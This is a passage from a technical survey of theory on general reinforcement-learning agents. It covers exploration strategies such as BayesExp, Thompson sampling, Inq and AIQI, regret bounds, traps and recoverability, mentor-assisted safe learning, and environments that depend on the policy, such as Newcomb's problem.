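Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic MDPs, which he defines as MDPs where some policy visits every state infinitely often. Here πₜ ignores the history, acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities and then acts optimally for the estimates. This works after any history if the horizon grows without limit, since exploration then takes up a shrinking share of the remaining weight. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), a hundred steps of exploration carry 10% of the remaining weight at step 900 but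 only 0.1% at step 99,900. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore strongly optimal in any countable class of ergodic MDPs. Under geometric discounting, a hundred steps always carry the same share, and a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from learning even in this class.

A long horizon helps in ergodic MDPs, where the time needed to explore is fixed, but it hurts in the class of all computable environments, because some of them require tests as long as the horizon.

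### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy. It measures what it learns from further actions and percepts h′ by the information gain

IG(h′ | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | hh′) · ln( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) )

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones. Pure noise has no information gain, because it favours no environment over another.

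BayesExp uses a sequence of thresholds εₜ that decrease to zero. If some policy has an expected information gain above εₜ over the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps, the agent follows the most informative policy for that many steps. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. The Bayes-optimal robot that gives weight 0.4 to an open doorway and 0.6 to a hole never moves. Moving would reveal which one is there and has an expected information gain of 0.4 · ln(1/0.4) + 0.6 · ln(1/0.6), or about 0.67, so BayesExp moves once εₜ falls below that value.

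Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class if the horizon never shrinks and Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t. Roughly, the amount to learn is limited and each exploration phase is expected to yield more than εₜ of it, so there can be only about 1/εₜ phases. Each phase lasts Hₜ(εₜ) steps, so under this condition the fraction of time spent exploring tends to zero. Thresholds εₜ that satisfy the condition exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than t.

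### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores without measuring information. In Leike's version, the agent draws an environment ρ at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for ρ for Hₜ(εₜ) steps, and then draws again. The robot at the doorway draws the environment with the open doorway with probability 0.4 each time, so it soon tries to move.

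Leike proves that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment, with no condition on how the horizon grows. Merging implies that, with high probability, nearly all of the agent's weight eventually lies on environments that predict almost the same percepts as μ under the Thompson policy. The proof has to extend this agreement to the policies the agent might draw. If a plausible environment ν keeps a weight of at least w, the agent follows ν's optimal policy throughout the next horizon with probability at least w². (The square is there because the agent may draw again during that time and has to pick ν twice.) Two environments whose predictions differ by D under the Thompson policy therefore differ by at most D/w² under ν's optimal policy. For a sampled environment ρ, with π_μ and π_ρ optimal for μ and ρ, this gives

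V_μ^∗ ≈ V_ρ^{π_μ} ≤ V_ρ^∗ ≈ V_μ^{π_ρ}

So the policy that is optimal for the sample is also nearly optimal for the truth.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows each sampled policy for a whole horizon. In Leike's counterexample, β gives reward ½ and α gives none in the true environment. In each of infinitely many alternatives, pressing α twice in a row gives access to a better reward, but only after some step k that differs between the alternatives. An alternative loses no posterior weight until the agent tests it after its step k, so the agent keeps testing. The tests become rare enough that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value vanishes. But after the first α of each test, the agent must press α again, although switching to β would be better. The gap is then at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and with probability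 one this happens infinitely often.

Optimality in mean also allows slow learning. Suppose arm 1 of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent with equal prior weights pulls only arm 1. Thompson sampling tries about 50 zero-reward arms on average, each for a full effective horizon, to gain an extra 0.01 per step.

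### Strong optimality without commitment

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the first policy that is strongly optimal over all computable probabilistic environments. Their agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length m. For each m, and each k from 0 to m − 1, it looks at the m-step plan that had the highest expected information gain k steps ago, and takes that plan's next action with probability

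min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain of the plan )

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term ensures that the probabilities never sum to more than 1.

Inq does not commit to finishing an expedition. It completes a three-step expedition only if it randomly chooses that expedition three times in a row, each time with probability at most 1/36, so this happens at most about once in 47,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues explain that if an agent always finished its long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, as happens with Thompson sampling.

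The proof assumes that the prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected information gain of every expedition then tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. If the mixture still predicted the results of some m-step plan wrongly, an expedition could gain information by trying it. The mixture's predictions therefore become accurate for all plans of any fixed length, which is enough to choose nearly optimal actions if the horizon is bounded. The "up" and "down" argument does not apply to Inq, because there is no step T after which Inq is certain never to play "down" three times in a row.

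### AIQI: optimality without a model of the environment

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all plan with models of the environment. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI, which predicts its own future reward directly. At each step AIQI considers every action a and predicts the return, the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. Its predictor ψ is a Bayesian mixture, and the estimated value of the action is

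Q̂(h, a) = Σ_z z · ψ(z | ha)

where z runs over the possible rounded returns. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random.

The agent knows the return from step t only after H rewards have come in. AIQI therefore uses N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. The predictor for step t learns from the returns from steps t − N, t − 2N and so on, which are all complete by step t.

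The grain-of-truth condition is more demanding for AIQI than for a model-based agent. Each predictor must give positive weight to the distribution of returns that results when AIQI acts in the true environment. That distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

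Under this condition AIQI is strongly ε-optimal, meaning that with probability one its gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random action in a thousand steps and requires at least 1,000 levels of return. It also calls for returns over 66 steps and at least 104 predictors. The proof adds up one-step gaps and allots a fifth of ε to each source of error:

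- rewards beyond the stretch of future steps that the proof examines
- rounding of the returns
- cutting the returns off after H steps
- random actions
- remaining errors of prediction

The proof uses 38 predictors beyond the first 66 because it has to bound prediction errors on hypothetical future histories as well as the current one. Kim and Lee use the same technique for a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions.

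AIQI is also eventually ε-optimal for the mixture ξ, so it approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour. This is consistent with Orseau's result because constant exploration makes ξ accurate enough on AIQI's own histories for Bayes-optimal and truly optimal behaviour to have nearly the same value, whereas ξ may not be accurate enough on AIXI's histories.

AIQI is not self-optimizing, because its predictions depend on the policy that produced the data. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, an episode gives reward 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 but later deviates, and, say, 0.2 if it starts with any other action. The earlier policy kept taking action 1 to the end in only a tenth of the episodes it started that way. From that history, AIQI learns that starting with action 1 has an expected reward of 0.1, half that of the alternatives, and it therefore avoids that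 action at the start. A Bayes-optimal agent that knows the environment takes action 1 at every step.

### What each theorem assumes

| Result | Grain of truth | Horizon | Uses policy independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deterministic policy is strongly optimal | not needed | any computable discount | no |
| No deterministic policy is weakly optimal | not needed | does not grow more slowly than t | no |
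| Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring | environment | any computable discount | yes |
| Self-optimizing theorem | environment | no condition in general; must grow without limit for ergodic MDPs | yes |
| Weak optimality with random bursts | environment, deterministic | geometric discounting | yes |
| BayesExp is weakly optimal | environment | never shrinks, grows more slowly than t | yes |
| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | environment | no condition | yes |
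| Inq is strongly optimal | environment, finite-entropy prior | bounded | yes |
| AIQI is strongly ε-optimal | returns under its own policy | bounded, weights shrink at least geometrically | for acting, not for predicting |

The two results on deterministic policies do not assume policy independence. Their counterexamples are environments that do not depend on the policy, so both results still hold if the class also includes environments that do.

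When the positive results apply what an agent learned while exploring to a policy that explores less or not at all, they assume that a policy affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Suppose a caretaker locks room B against every robot whose program ever moves at random. Inq, Thompson sampling and AIQI would always find the door locked, but a robot with the fixed program "move to B and stay" would get in. The proof for Thompson sampling then fails at the division by w², which is valid only if a stretch in which the agent happens to follow ν's optimal policy goes just as it would for an agent that has only that policy.

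AIQI's predictions would still converge in the caretaker's flat, because they concern only its own returns. The proof that good predictions lead to good actions would fail, because it compares AIQI with the optimal policy in one fixed environment ν.

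## Traps, recoverability and regret bounds

Asymptotic optimality ignores losses that the agent can no longer repair, but regret counts them. The regret of a policy π in environment μ after m steps is

R_m(π, μ) = max_π′ E_μ^π′[r₁ + … + rₘ] − E_μ^π[r₁ + … + rₘ]

Regret compares a policy π with the policy that collects the most undiscounted reward from the first step onwards. A class of environments is learnable if a single policy has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that R_m/m tends to zero, where R_m is the regret after m steps.

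The class of all computable environments is not learnable, as Hutter's pair of environments from the discussion of Pareto optimality shows. In μ₁, taking action α first leads to reward 0 forever, and taking β first leads to reward 1 forever. In μ₂ the actions are swapped. Over m steps, a policy that starts with α with probability p has regret pm in μ₁ and (1 − p)m in μ₂. These sum to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Learning cannot reduce this regret, because the first action determines all later rewards and the policy can only find out which environment it is in by taking that action.

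*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. Asymptotic optimality does not penalise entering traps, as the example of the hole in the doorway showed. In Hutter's pair, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, even one that enters the trap, because no policy does better from there.

### Regret bounds for Markov decision processes

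Most regret bounds exclude traps by assumption. For MDPs with finitely many states there are several such assumptions, and their names vary between authors:

- An MDP is ergodic in Leike's sense if every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps.
- It is communicating if, for any two states, at least one policy does so.
- It is weakly communicating if this holds for all states except some that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does.

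The last two definitions follow *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024). Leike uses "weakly communicating" for what Boone and Zhang call "communicating". Hutter's definition of "ergodic" requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often, and in a finite MDP this also amounts to communicating.

The two-room flat with a perfect sensor is a communicating MDP. It is not ergodic in Leike's sense, because a robot that always stays never reaches the other room. If the robot starts on a ramp and slides into the flat whatever it does, the MDP is only weakly communicating. If the doorway has a hole that the robot can't get out of, the MDP is not ergodic, communicating or weakly communicating.

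The diameter D of an MDP is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy for the trip. In the flat, a move succeeds with probability 0.9, so D is 1/0.9, or about 1.1 steps.

Regret in this literature is usually m · g\* minus the rewards collected, where g\* is the highest possible long-run average reward. The bias h\*(s) is how much total reward an optimal agent gains or loses in the long run by starting in state s, and its span is the difference between its highest and lowest values. In the flat, g\* is 1, and an optimal robot that starts in A loses on average 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/9 of a reward before it gets to B, so the span is 1/9. Staying in A loses the robot one reward, and so does moving out of B once we include the way back. The robot's expected regret therefore equals its expected number of wrong actions to within 1/9.

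The best-known algorithm for this setting is UCRL2, by Auer and colleagues, which explores through optimism. It keeps a set of all MDPs that are plausible given the data and follows the policy with the highest average reward in any of them. It recomputes the set and the policy when the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. The agent either earns the reward it expected or collects data that shrink the set. This works only if the agent can get back from any state that a wrong guess leads it to.

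With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Boone and Zhang give UCRL2's regret as at most

D · S · √(A · m)

For every algorithm, there are MDPs where the regret is at least of order √(D · S · A · m). The √m arises because it takes about 1/δ² trials to notice that one action is worse than another by δ per step. Within m steps, the agent therefore cannot notice differences much below 1/√m, and taking an action that is worse by that amount for m steps adds about √m to the regret.

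For 10 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the upper bound is about 447,000 and the lower bound about 32,000. Later work narrowed this gap and replaced the diameter with the span, which is never larger and can be much smaller. If 100 rooms in a row all give the same reward, the diameter is 110 steps, but the span is 0 because the robot's starting room doesn't affect how much reward it gets.

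The lower bound in terms of the span is of order √(span · S · A · m). An algorithm from *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) was the first to match it, but it has to know the span in advance and solve optimisation problems that have no known efficient solution. Boone and Zhang's algorithm doesn't need to know the span, runs in polynomial time and covers all weakly communicating MDPs. It estimates the bias from the data and considers only optimistic values that fit this estimate. It also limits how much optimism about the transitions can raise an action's value.

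The bound also has a second term, of order span · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · m^(9/20), which grows more slowly than √m but starts out much larger. Even with two states, two actions and a span of 1, it exceeds the first term until m reaches about 10¹⁸. The bound therefore gives the optimal rate only for extremely long runs.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of states and actions, an algorithm that knows the span H can achieve regret of order √(H · m) + H. The second term is the initial regret, which does not grow with m. The only earlier algorithm that achieved the optimal rate by knowing H had initial regret of order H⁶. Without knowing H, no algorithm with the optimal rate can reduce the initial regret below order H². With H = 100, the √m term exceeds the initial regret after about 100 steps if the initial regret is H, a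 million if it is H², and 10²² if it is H⁶.

### Recovery in history-based environments

A history-based environment may never return to an earlier state, so these definitions do not apply to it directly. But the agent only needs to get back to high rewards.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, make this precise. They imagine one person who has acted optimally from the start, and another who makes k mistakes and then learns what the environment is. An environment is value-stable if the second person can catch up with the first except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. Formally, for every history h of k − 1 steps there is a policy such that

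P(R\* − R > d(k, ε) + nε | h) ≤ φ(n, ε)

R is the reward this policy collects from step k to step k + n, and R\* is a reference total for the same steps, which one can think of as the expected reward of the person who made no mistakes. For every ε > 0, d(k, ε)/k tends to zero and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite. The average of the reference rewards must converge to the best possible long-run average.

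For every countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy that achieves the best long-run average reward in each of them with probability one. In the deterministic case, the policy exploits the first environment that fits the agent's history, and occasionally tries out another in which a higher average reward is possible. If the expected reward doesn't come, the policy discards that environment. Each trial may leave the agent in a bad position, but value-stability keeps the reward lost while recovering small compared with the time already spent.

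Finite communicating MDPs are value-stable, and so are tasks where the agent only predicts a sequence that its actions cannot influence. Ryabko and Hutter also describe an agent that moves along an infinite row of slot machines. If one action takes it straight back to the first machine, the environment is value-stable. If it must go back one machine at a time and only the first machine gives reward, an agent that has moved k steps away needs another k steps to return. The agent can still reach the best long-run average reward, but the environment is not value-stable.

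The theorem fails if the reward lost in recovery is proportional to k. In Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample, action a always gives reward 1. In one environment, action b always gives 0. Each of infinitely many other environments has its own threshold s. There, b gives 2 once the agent has played a at least s times and has played b more times in a row than it has played a in total. To find the reward of 2 for every s, a policy has to keep making runs of b that are longer than its total number of plays of a. In the environment where b always gives 0, the policy's average reward then falls to ½ or below infinitely often, although always playing a would give an average of 1.

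If the environment contains traps, Ryabko and Hutter can still guarantee, under a similar stability condition, the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible history. For Hutter's pair of environments, this guarantees only an average reward of 0, because the worst history leads to reward 0 forever.

### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike's recoverability condition uses discounted value instead of average reward. Let π\* be the optimal policy for μ. The environment is recoverable if

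max_π | E_μ^{π\*}[V_μ^∗(hₜ)] − E_μ^π[V_μ^∗(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞

The first term is the value of having acted optimally all along. The second is the value of following some other policy π, however bad, until step t and acting optimally from then on. The two have to become equal in the long run. (Ryabko and Hutter also use the word "recoverable", but for environments like the row of slot machines, where the agent can regain the best average eventually, however long it takes.)

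Leike proves that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment μ if the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in μ, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

The proof compares π with the policy πₘ that collects the most reward in the first m steps. For large t,

E^{πₘ}[V^{πₘ}] ≤ E^{πₘ}[V^∗] ≈ E^π[V^∗] ≈ E^π[V^π]

where all values are those in μ after hₜ. The first step holds because no policy exceeds the optimal value. The second is recoverability, applied to both policies, and the third is asymptotic optimality in mean. Now let dₖ be the expected reward of πₘ at step k minus that of π. The chain implies that, from some step t₀ on, the discounted average of dₜ, dₜ₊₁, … is below ε. Recoverability covers all policies at once, so the same t₀ works for every m.

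Regret is the plain sum of the dₖ, not a discounted average. Leike therefore adds up the inequalities for different t with weights chosen so that each dₖ from step t₀ to step m counts exactly once. These weights are nonnegative because the discount weights never increase. The result is

d₁ + … + dₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + Hₘ(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

The last term appears because the discounted averages also include rewards after step m. When the bound is divided by m, every term except ε goes to zero as m grows, and ε can be arbitrarily small. With the subgeometric weights e^(−√t)/√t, ε = 0.01 and a million steps, the bound is t₀ plus about 19,400 (1.9% of the possible reward).

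Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so under these conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The theorem gives no rate, because t₀ may be very large.

Geometric discounting meets the three conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy because the horizon does not grow, so the environment would have to allow faster recovery as time passes. Even the two-room flat is not recoverable under geometric discounting. With weights 0.9ᵗ, the optimal value is 1 in room B and 0.989 in room A, and this difference never shrinks for a robot that has stayed in A. If the horizon grows without limit, the reward lost on one trip becomes negligible, and Leike notes that every finite communicating POMDP is then recoverable.

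The result can fail without this restriction. Suppose a robot can earn 0.1 per step where it is, or walk 30 steps without reward to a room that pays 1 per step. With weights 0.9ᵗ, the normalized value of walking is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, compared with 0.1 for staying, so the optimal policy is to stay. The robot's regret then grows by 0.9 per step, even though its policy is optimal under its own discounting and it could start walking at any time.

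The theorem can also fail if the horizon grows in proportion to t, as under power discounting. A policy may then infinitely often spend a fixed share of its horizon on exploration, and each time it forgoes an amount equal to a fixed share of all the reward so far. The converse of the theorem is false, because the earlier robot that misses a reward only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, but its gap does not tend to zero.

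### Destroyed or incapacitated

Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality can be harmful. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any event E, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability one either happen or stop being accessible. E stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan of k steps would bring E about with probability at least ε.

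The proof first shows that such an agent never stops trying any computable plan in any recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often. This assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, since otherwise it would have nothing to gain. Suppose the agent carries out a plan n − 1 times in such a situation and then never again. As in the example with "up" and "down", another computable environment is identical to the true one until the plan has run n times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. In that environment the agent would stop one attempt before reaching this reward, so it would not be strongly optimal.

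If the flat has a staircase and each attempt to climb it destroys the robot with probability 0.01, the robot's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. It can escape destruction only if it loses access to the staircase, for example because its motor fails. The paper calls this incapacitation when it happens to an advanced agent in the real world. The term does not apply to a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

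A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents if the dangerous opportunity recurs with positive frequency. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even without the assumption about the agent's value.

This seems to be a fault in the criterion, not the three algorithms. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment must allow for one where falling down the stairs for the five-hundredth time leads to very high reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore think it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring.

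### Asking an adviser

An agent that cannot test a dangerous action safely needs information from somewhere else. Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The setting is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, geometric discounting, and N hypotheses, each about both the transition probabilities and the adviser's policy. Kosoy assumes that one of them is true and that the adviser is "ε-sane":

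- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- In every state, the adviser takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

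This solves the problem posed by Hutter's pair of environments. The adviser never starts with α in μ₁ and never starts with β in μ₂, so neither action is safe under both hypotheses. The agent delegates its first action and identifies the environment from the adviser's choice.

With discount factor γ, Kosoy bounds the regret, as a share of the maximum total reward, by a multiple of (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸, these powers are 0.01 and 100, but the regret bound also has a factor that grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). The agent has to know γ in advance because the length of each sampling period and the threshold depend on it.

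Delegating every action to the adviser would not guarantee sublinear regret. In a bandit problem no action is a trap, so an adviser who pulls arms at random is ε-sane for small enough ε, and copying that adviser gives linear regret. Kosoy's agent instead uses the adviser to learn which actions are safe and finds the best ones itself.

The *Curiosity* paper proposes an agent for general histories, called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It has one prior over computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Each prior must give the truth positive weight and have finite entropy. Like Inq, Mentee explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. If the effective horizon is bounded, its performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. But it has no protection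 against a reckless mentor.

Both approaches need Bayesian inference. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that situations can be compared. Let q(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and let π^M be the mentor's policy. Their assumption, called local generalization, is that for some constant L

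| q(s, π^M(s)) − q(s, π^M(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

so what the mentor does in s′ is nearly as safe in a similar situation s. The overall chance of survival is the product of the q values, which makes the goal stricter than usual. A risk of 0.001 per step looks small on average, but over 10,000 steps it leaves a survival chance of about 0.005%.

Local generalization is not enough by itself; the mentor's policy also has to come from a class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

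*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to reward in MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. It takes the predicted action if the mentor took that action in a nearby earlier state, and otherwise asks the mentor for help. Both its regret and its number of questions grow sublinearly.

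The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This class is learnable if it has finite Littlestone dimension, which bounds the number of prediction errors on any sequence of states. It is also learnable under the weaker condition of finite VC dimension, provided that the probability of any set of states is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under some reference distribution.

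The agent never sees its rewards, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bounds on catastrophe therefore hold for every choice of q at once. To derive a reward guarantee from the safety guarantee, the proof uses a q that captures certain transition probabilities of the MDP.

When each state is described by n numbers, the number of questions the agent asks its mentor over m steps is of order m^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1, and 534,000 for n = 10. An agent that needs many numbers to describe each state would therefore depend on its mentor for a very long time.

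Kosoy measures regret against the best policy. Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor, who may be far from optimal, but they need neither a finite number of states nor a finite list of hypotheses. In both papers, the adviser's choice depends only on the current state. Mentee's mentor may use the whole history, so it could react to how often the agent has asked. None of the three results covers an adviser who reads the agent's program and behaves differently for different programs.

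### What the other policy would have met

A regret bound compares what happened with what would have happened under another policy. Plaut and colleagues note that researchers make this comparison in two ways. Standard online learning evaluates the other policy on the inputs the agent received. In their own definition, the agent and a mentor start in the same state, and each then produces its own sequence of states. Only the second version penalises an agent for entering a trap.

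Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari drew this distinction in 2012 for bandit problems against an adaptive adversary, whose rewards may depend on all earlier actions. If fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the reward at step t, the standard regret is

max_a Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

and policy regret, which they introduced, is

max_a Σ fₜ(a, …, a) − Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

In the first formula, the alternative action a replaces only the latest action, whereas in the second it replaces every action from the beginning, and the adversary reacts to the change.

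Standard regret can be zero when policy regret is large. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a game against an opponent who cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous action. Each round gives the agent 0.6 if both cooperate, 1 if only the agent defects, 0.2 if both defect, and 0 if only the opponent defects. An agent that always defects earns 200.8 in 1,000 rounds. Its standard regret is 0, because defecting is the best reply to the actions the opponent actually took. Its policy regret is 399.2, because an agent that always cooperated would have earned 600.

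Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the adversary's memory is unlimited. An adversary that permanently rewards or punishes the agent for its first action is enough to prove this, as in Hutter's pair of environments. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of steps, the agent can repeat each action in long blocks, so that most of the time the adversary remembers only the current action. This turns an algorithm with standard regret of order √m into one with policy regret of order m^(2/3).

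An adaptive adversary of this kind is an ordinary environment in Hutter's sense, since it responds to actions and not to the policy that chose them. Policy regret is then R_m with the alternatives restricted to policies that always take the same action. It evaluates each alternative on the history that policy would produce, but like R_m, it assumes that this history comes from the same μ.

The caretaker who locks room B against robots that act at random breaks this assumption. A Thompson-sampling robot faces a flat in which no policy can get into B, so its regret and its policy regret are both 0. But a robot with the fixed program "move to B and stay" would have found the door open and earned about 1 per step.

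## Environments that depend on the policy

If a flat's caretaker reads the robot's program, we need a family of environments to describe the flat, with one member ν_π for each policy π, rather than a single ν. As long as every member satisfies the chronological condition, each policy still has a history distribution and a value V(π). On-policy value convergence also still holds, because its proof involves only one policy. But the agent's data are no longer evidence about how the world would respond to another policy, even one that takes the same actions.

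Improving a policy one history at a time no longer works. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* discusses a standard example, counterfactual mugging. A stranger who can predict the agent tosses a coin. After heads, he asks the agent for $100. After tails, he gives it $10,000 if it would have paid after heads. The policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. But after heads, refusing is better by $100, so an agent that follows the Bellman equation refuses and gets $0. The equation treats the percept after tails as fixed, although that percept depends on what the agent would do after heads.

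An agent can avoid the error by comparing whole policies, but there are very many. With two actions and two readings, a deterministic ten-step policy chooses an action at 1,023 decision points, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies. The Bellman calculation has only about a million terms.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known policy-dependent environment is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise.

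Suppose the agent faces this choice repeatedly, and in each round the predictor fills the box with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent's current policy one-boxes. The agent then earns on average

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

per round. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy always one-boxes.

An action-value learner estimates the average reward of each action and shifts towards the better one. At p = 0.5, one-boxing earns $500,000 on average and two-boxing earns $501,000. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more at every p, because it adds the transparent box whatever the other box contains. The learner therefore keeps lowering p, and both averages fall until it earns $1,000 per round at p = 0. Its estimates are correct even there, since the predictor predicts two-boxing and leaves the other box empty, so one-boxing would earn nothing. The learner's comparison includes the $10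 that raising p by 0.01 costs through the agent's own actions, but omits the $10,000 it gains through the predictor.

Suppose instead that the predictor sees only past actions and fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxed in the previous round. The next percept then depends only on the history and the action, so policy independence holds, and the problem is an MDP whose state is the content of the box. A policy with a constant p still earns the same average. But one-boxing now costs $1,000 in this round and brings $1,000,000 in the next, which is worth $900,000 with weights 0.9ᵗ, so one-boxing is optimal under the Bellman equation. The two predictors can be distinguished if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action in every round. In the rounds that follow one-boxing, the predictor that reads the policy fills half of the boxes, while the one that reads past actions fills all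 of them.

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that this version is also an ordinary MDP, where one-boxing yields a full box with probability 0.99, for example. In the agent–environment interface, this is the same as filling the box after the choice.

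### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study MDPs whose transitions and rewards may also depend on the policy. In one of their examples, a self-driving car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, and careful driving may turn out better. But once other drivers know that self-driving cars are always careful, they cut them off more often, and careful driving loses some of its advantage.

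Let q_π(a | s) be the expected future reward of taking action a in state s when the environment responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action it may take has the highest q_π. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box.

Bell and colleagues prove that an action-value learner can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the learner takes the actions it rates highest with probability tending to 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Standard methods such as Q-learning satisfy the second condition if they explore for ever with suitable learning rates and the environment responds continuously to the policy. The theorem holds because, if the limit policy used an inferior action, the learner's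 estimates would eventually be accurate enough to rank that action below a better one, and the learner would move away from that policy.

If the learner does not explore forever, the necessary condition is weaker and requires only that all actions the policy takes have equal q_π. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, so a learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough can stay at the optimum. Some optimal policies fail even this condition. Suppose action 1 gives reward 1 − 100(p − ½)² and action 2 gives reward −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of action 1. The best p is 0.505, but the reward for action 1 is then higher by 1, so a learner would raise p further.

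Ratifiable policies can also differ in value. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, which earns 2, always choosing b, which earns 1, and choosing a with probability ⅓, which earns ⅔ on average.

If the environment responds continuously to the policy and has finitely many states and actions, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. In "Death in Damascus", Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in each city, Damascus or Aleppo, with the same probability that the agent goes there. Surviving is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose the city by tossing a fair coin, which is also optimal and earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner, which takes its favourite action except for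 occasional random exploration, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge.

Softmax learners, which choose better-rated actions with higher probability and gradually become more decisive, do better here. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The optimal policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability ⅔. The learners reliably reached this policy if they became decisive slowly enough.

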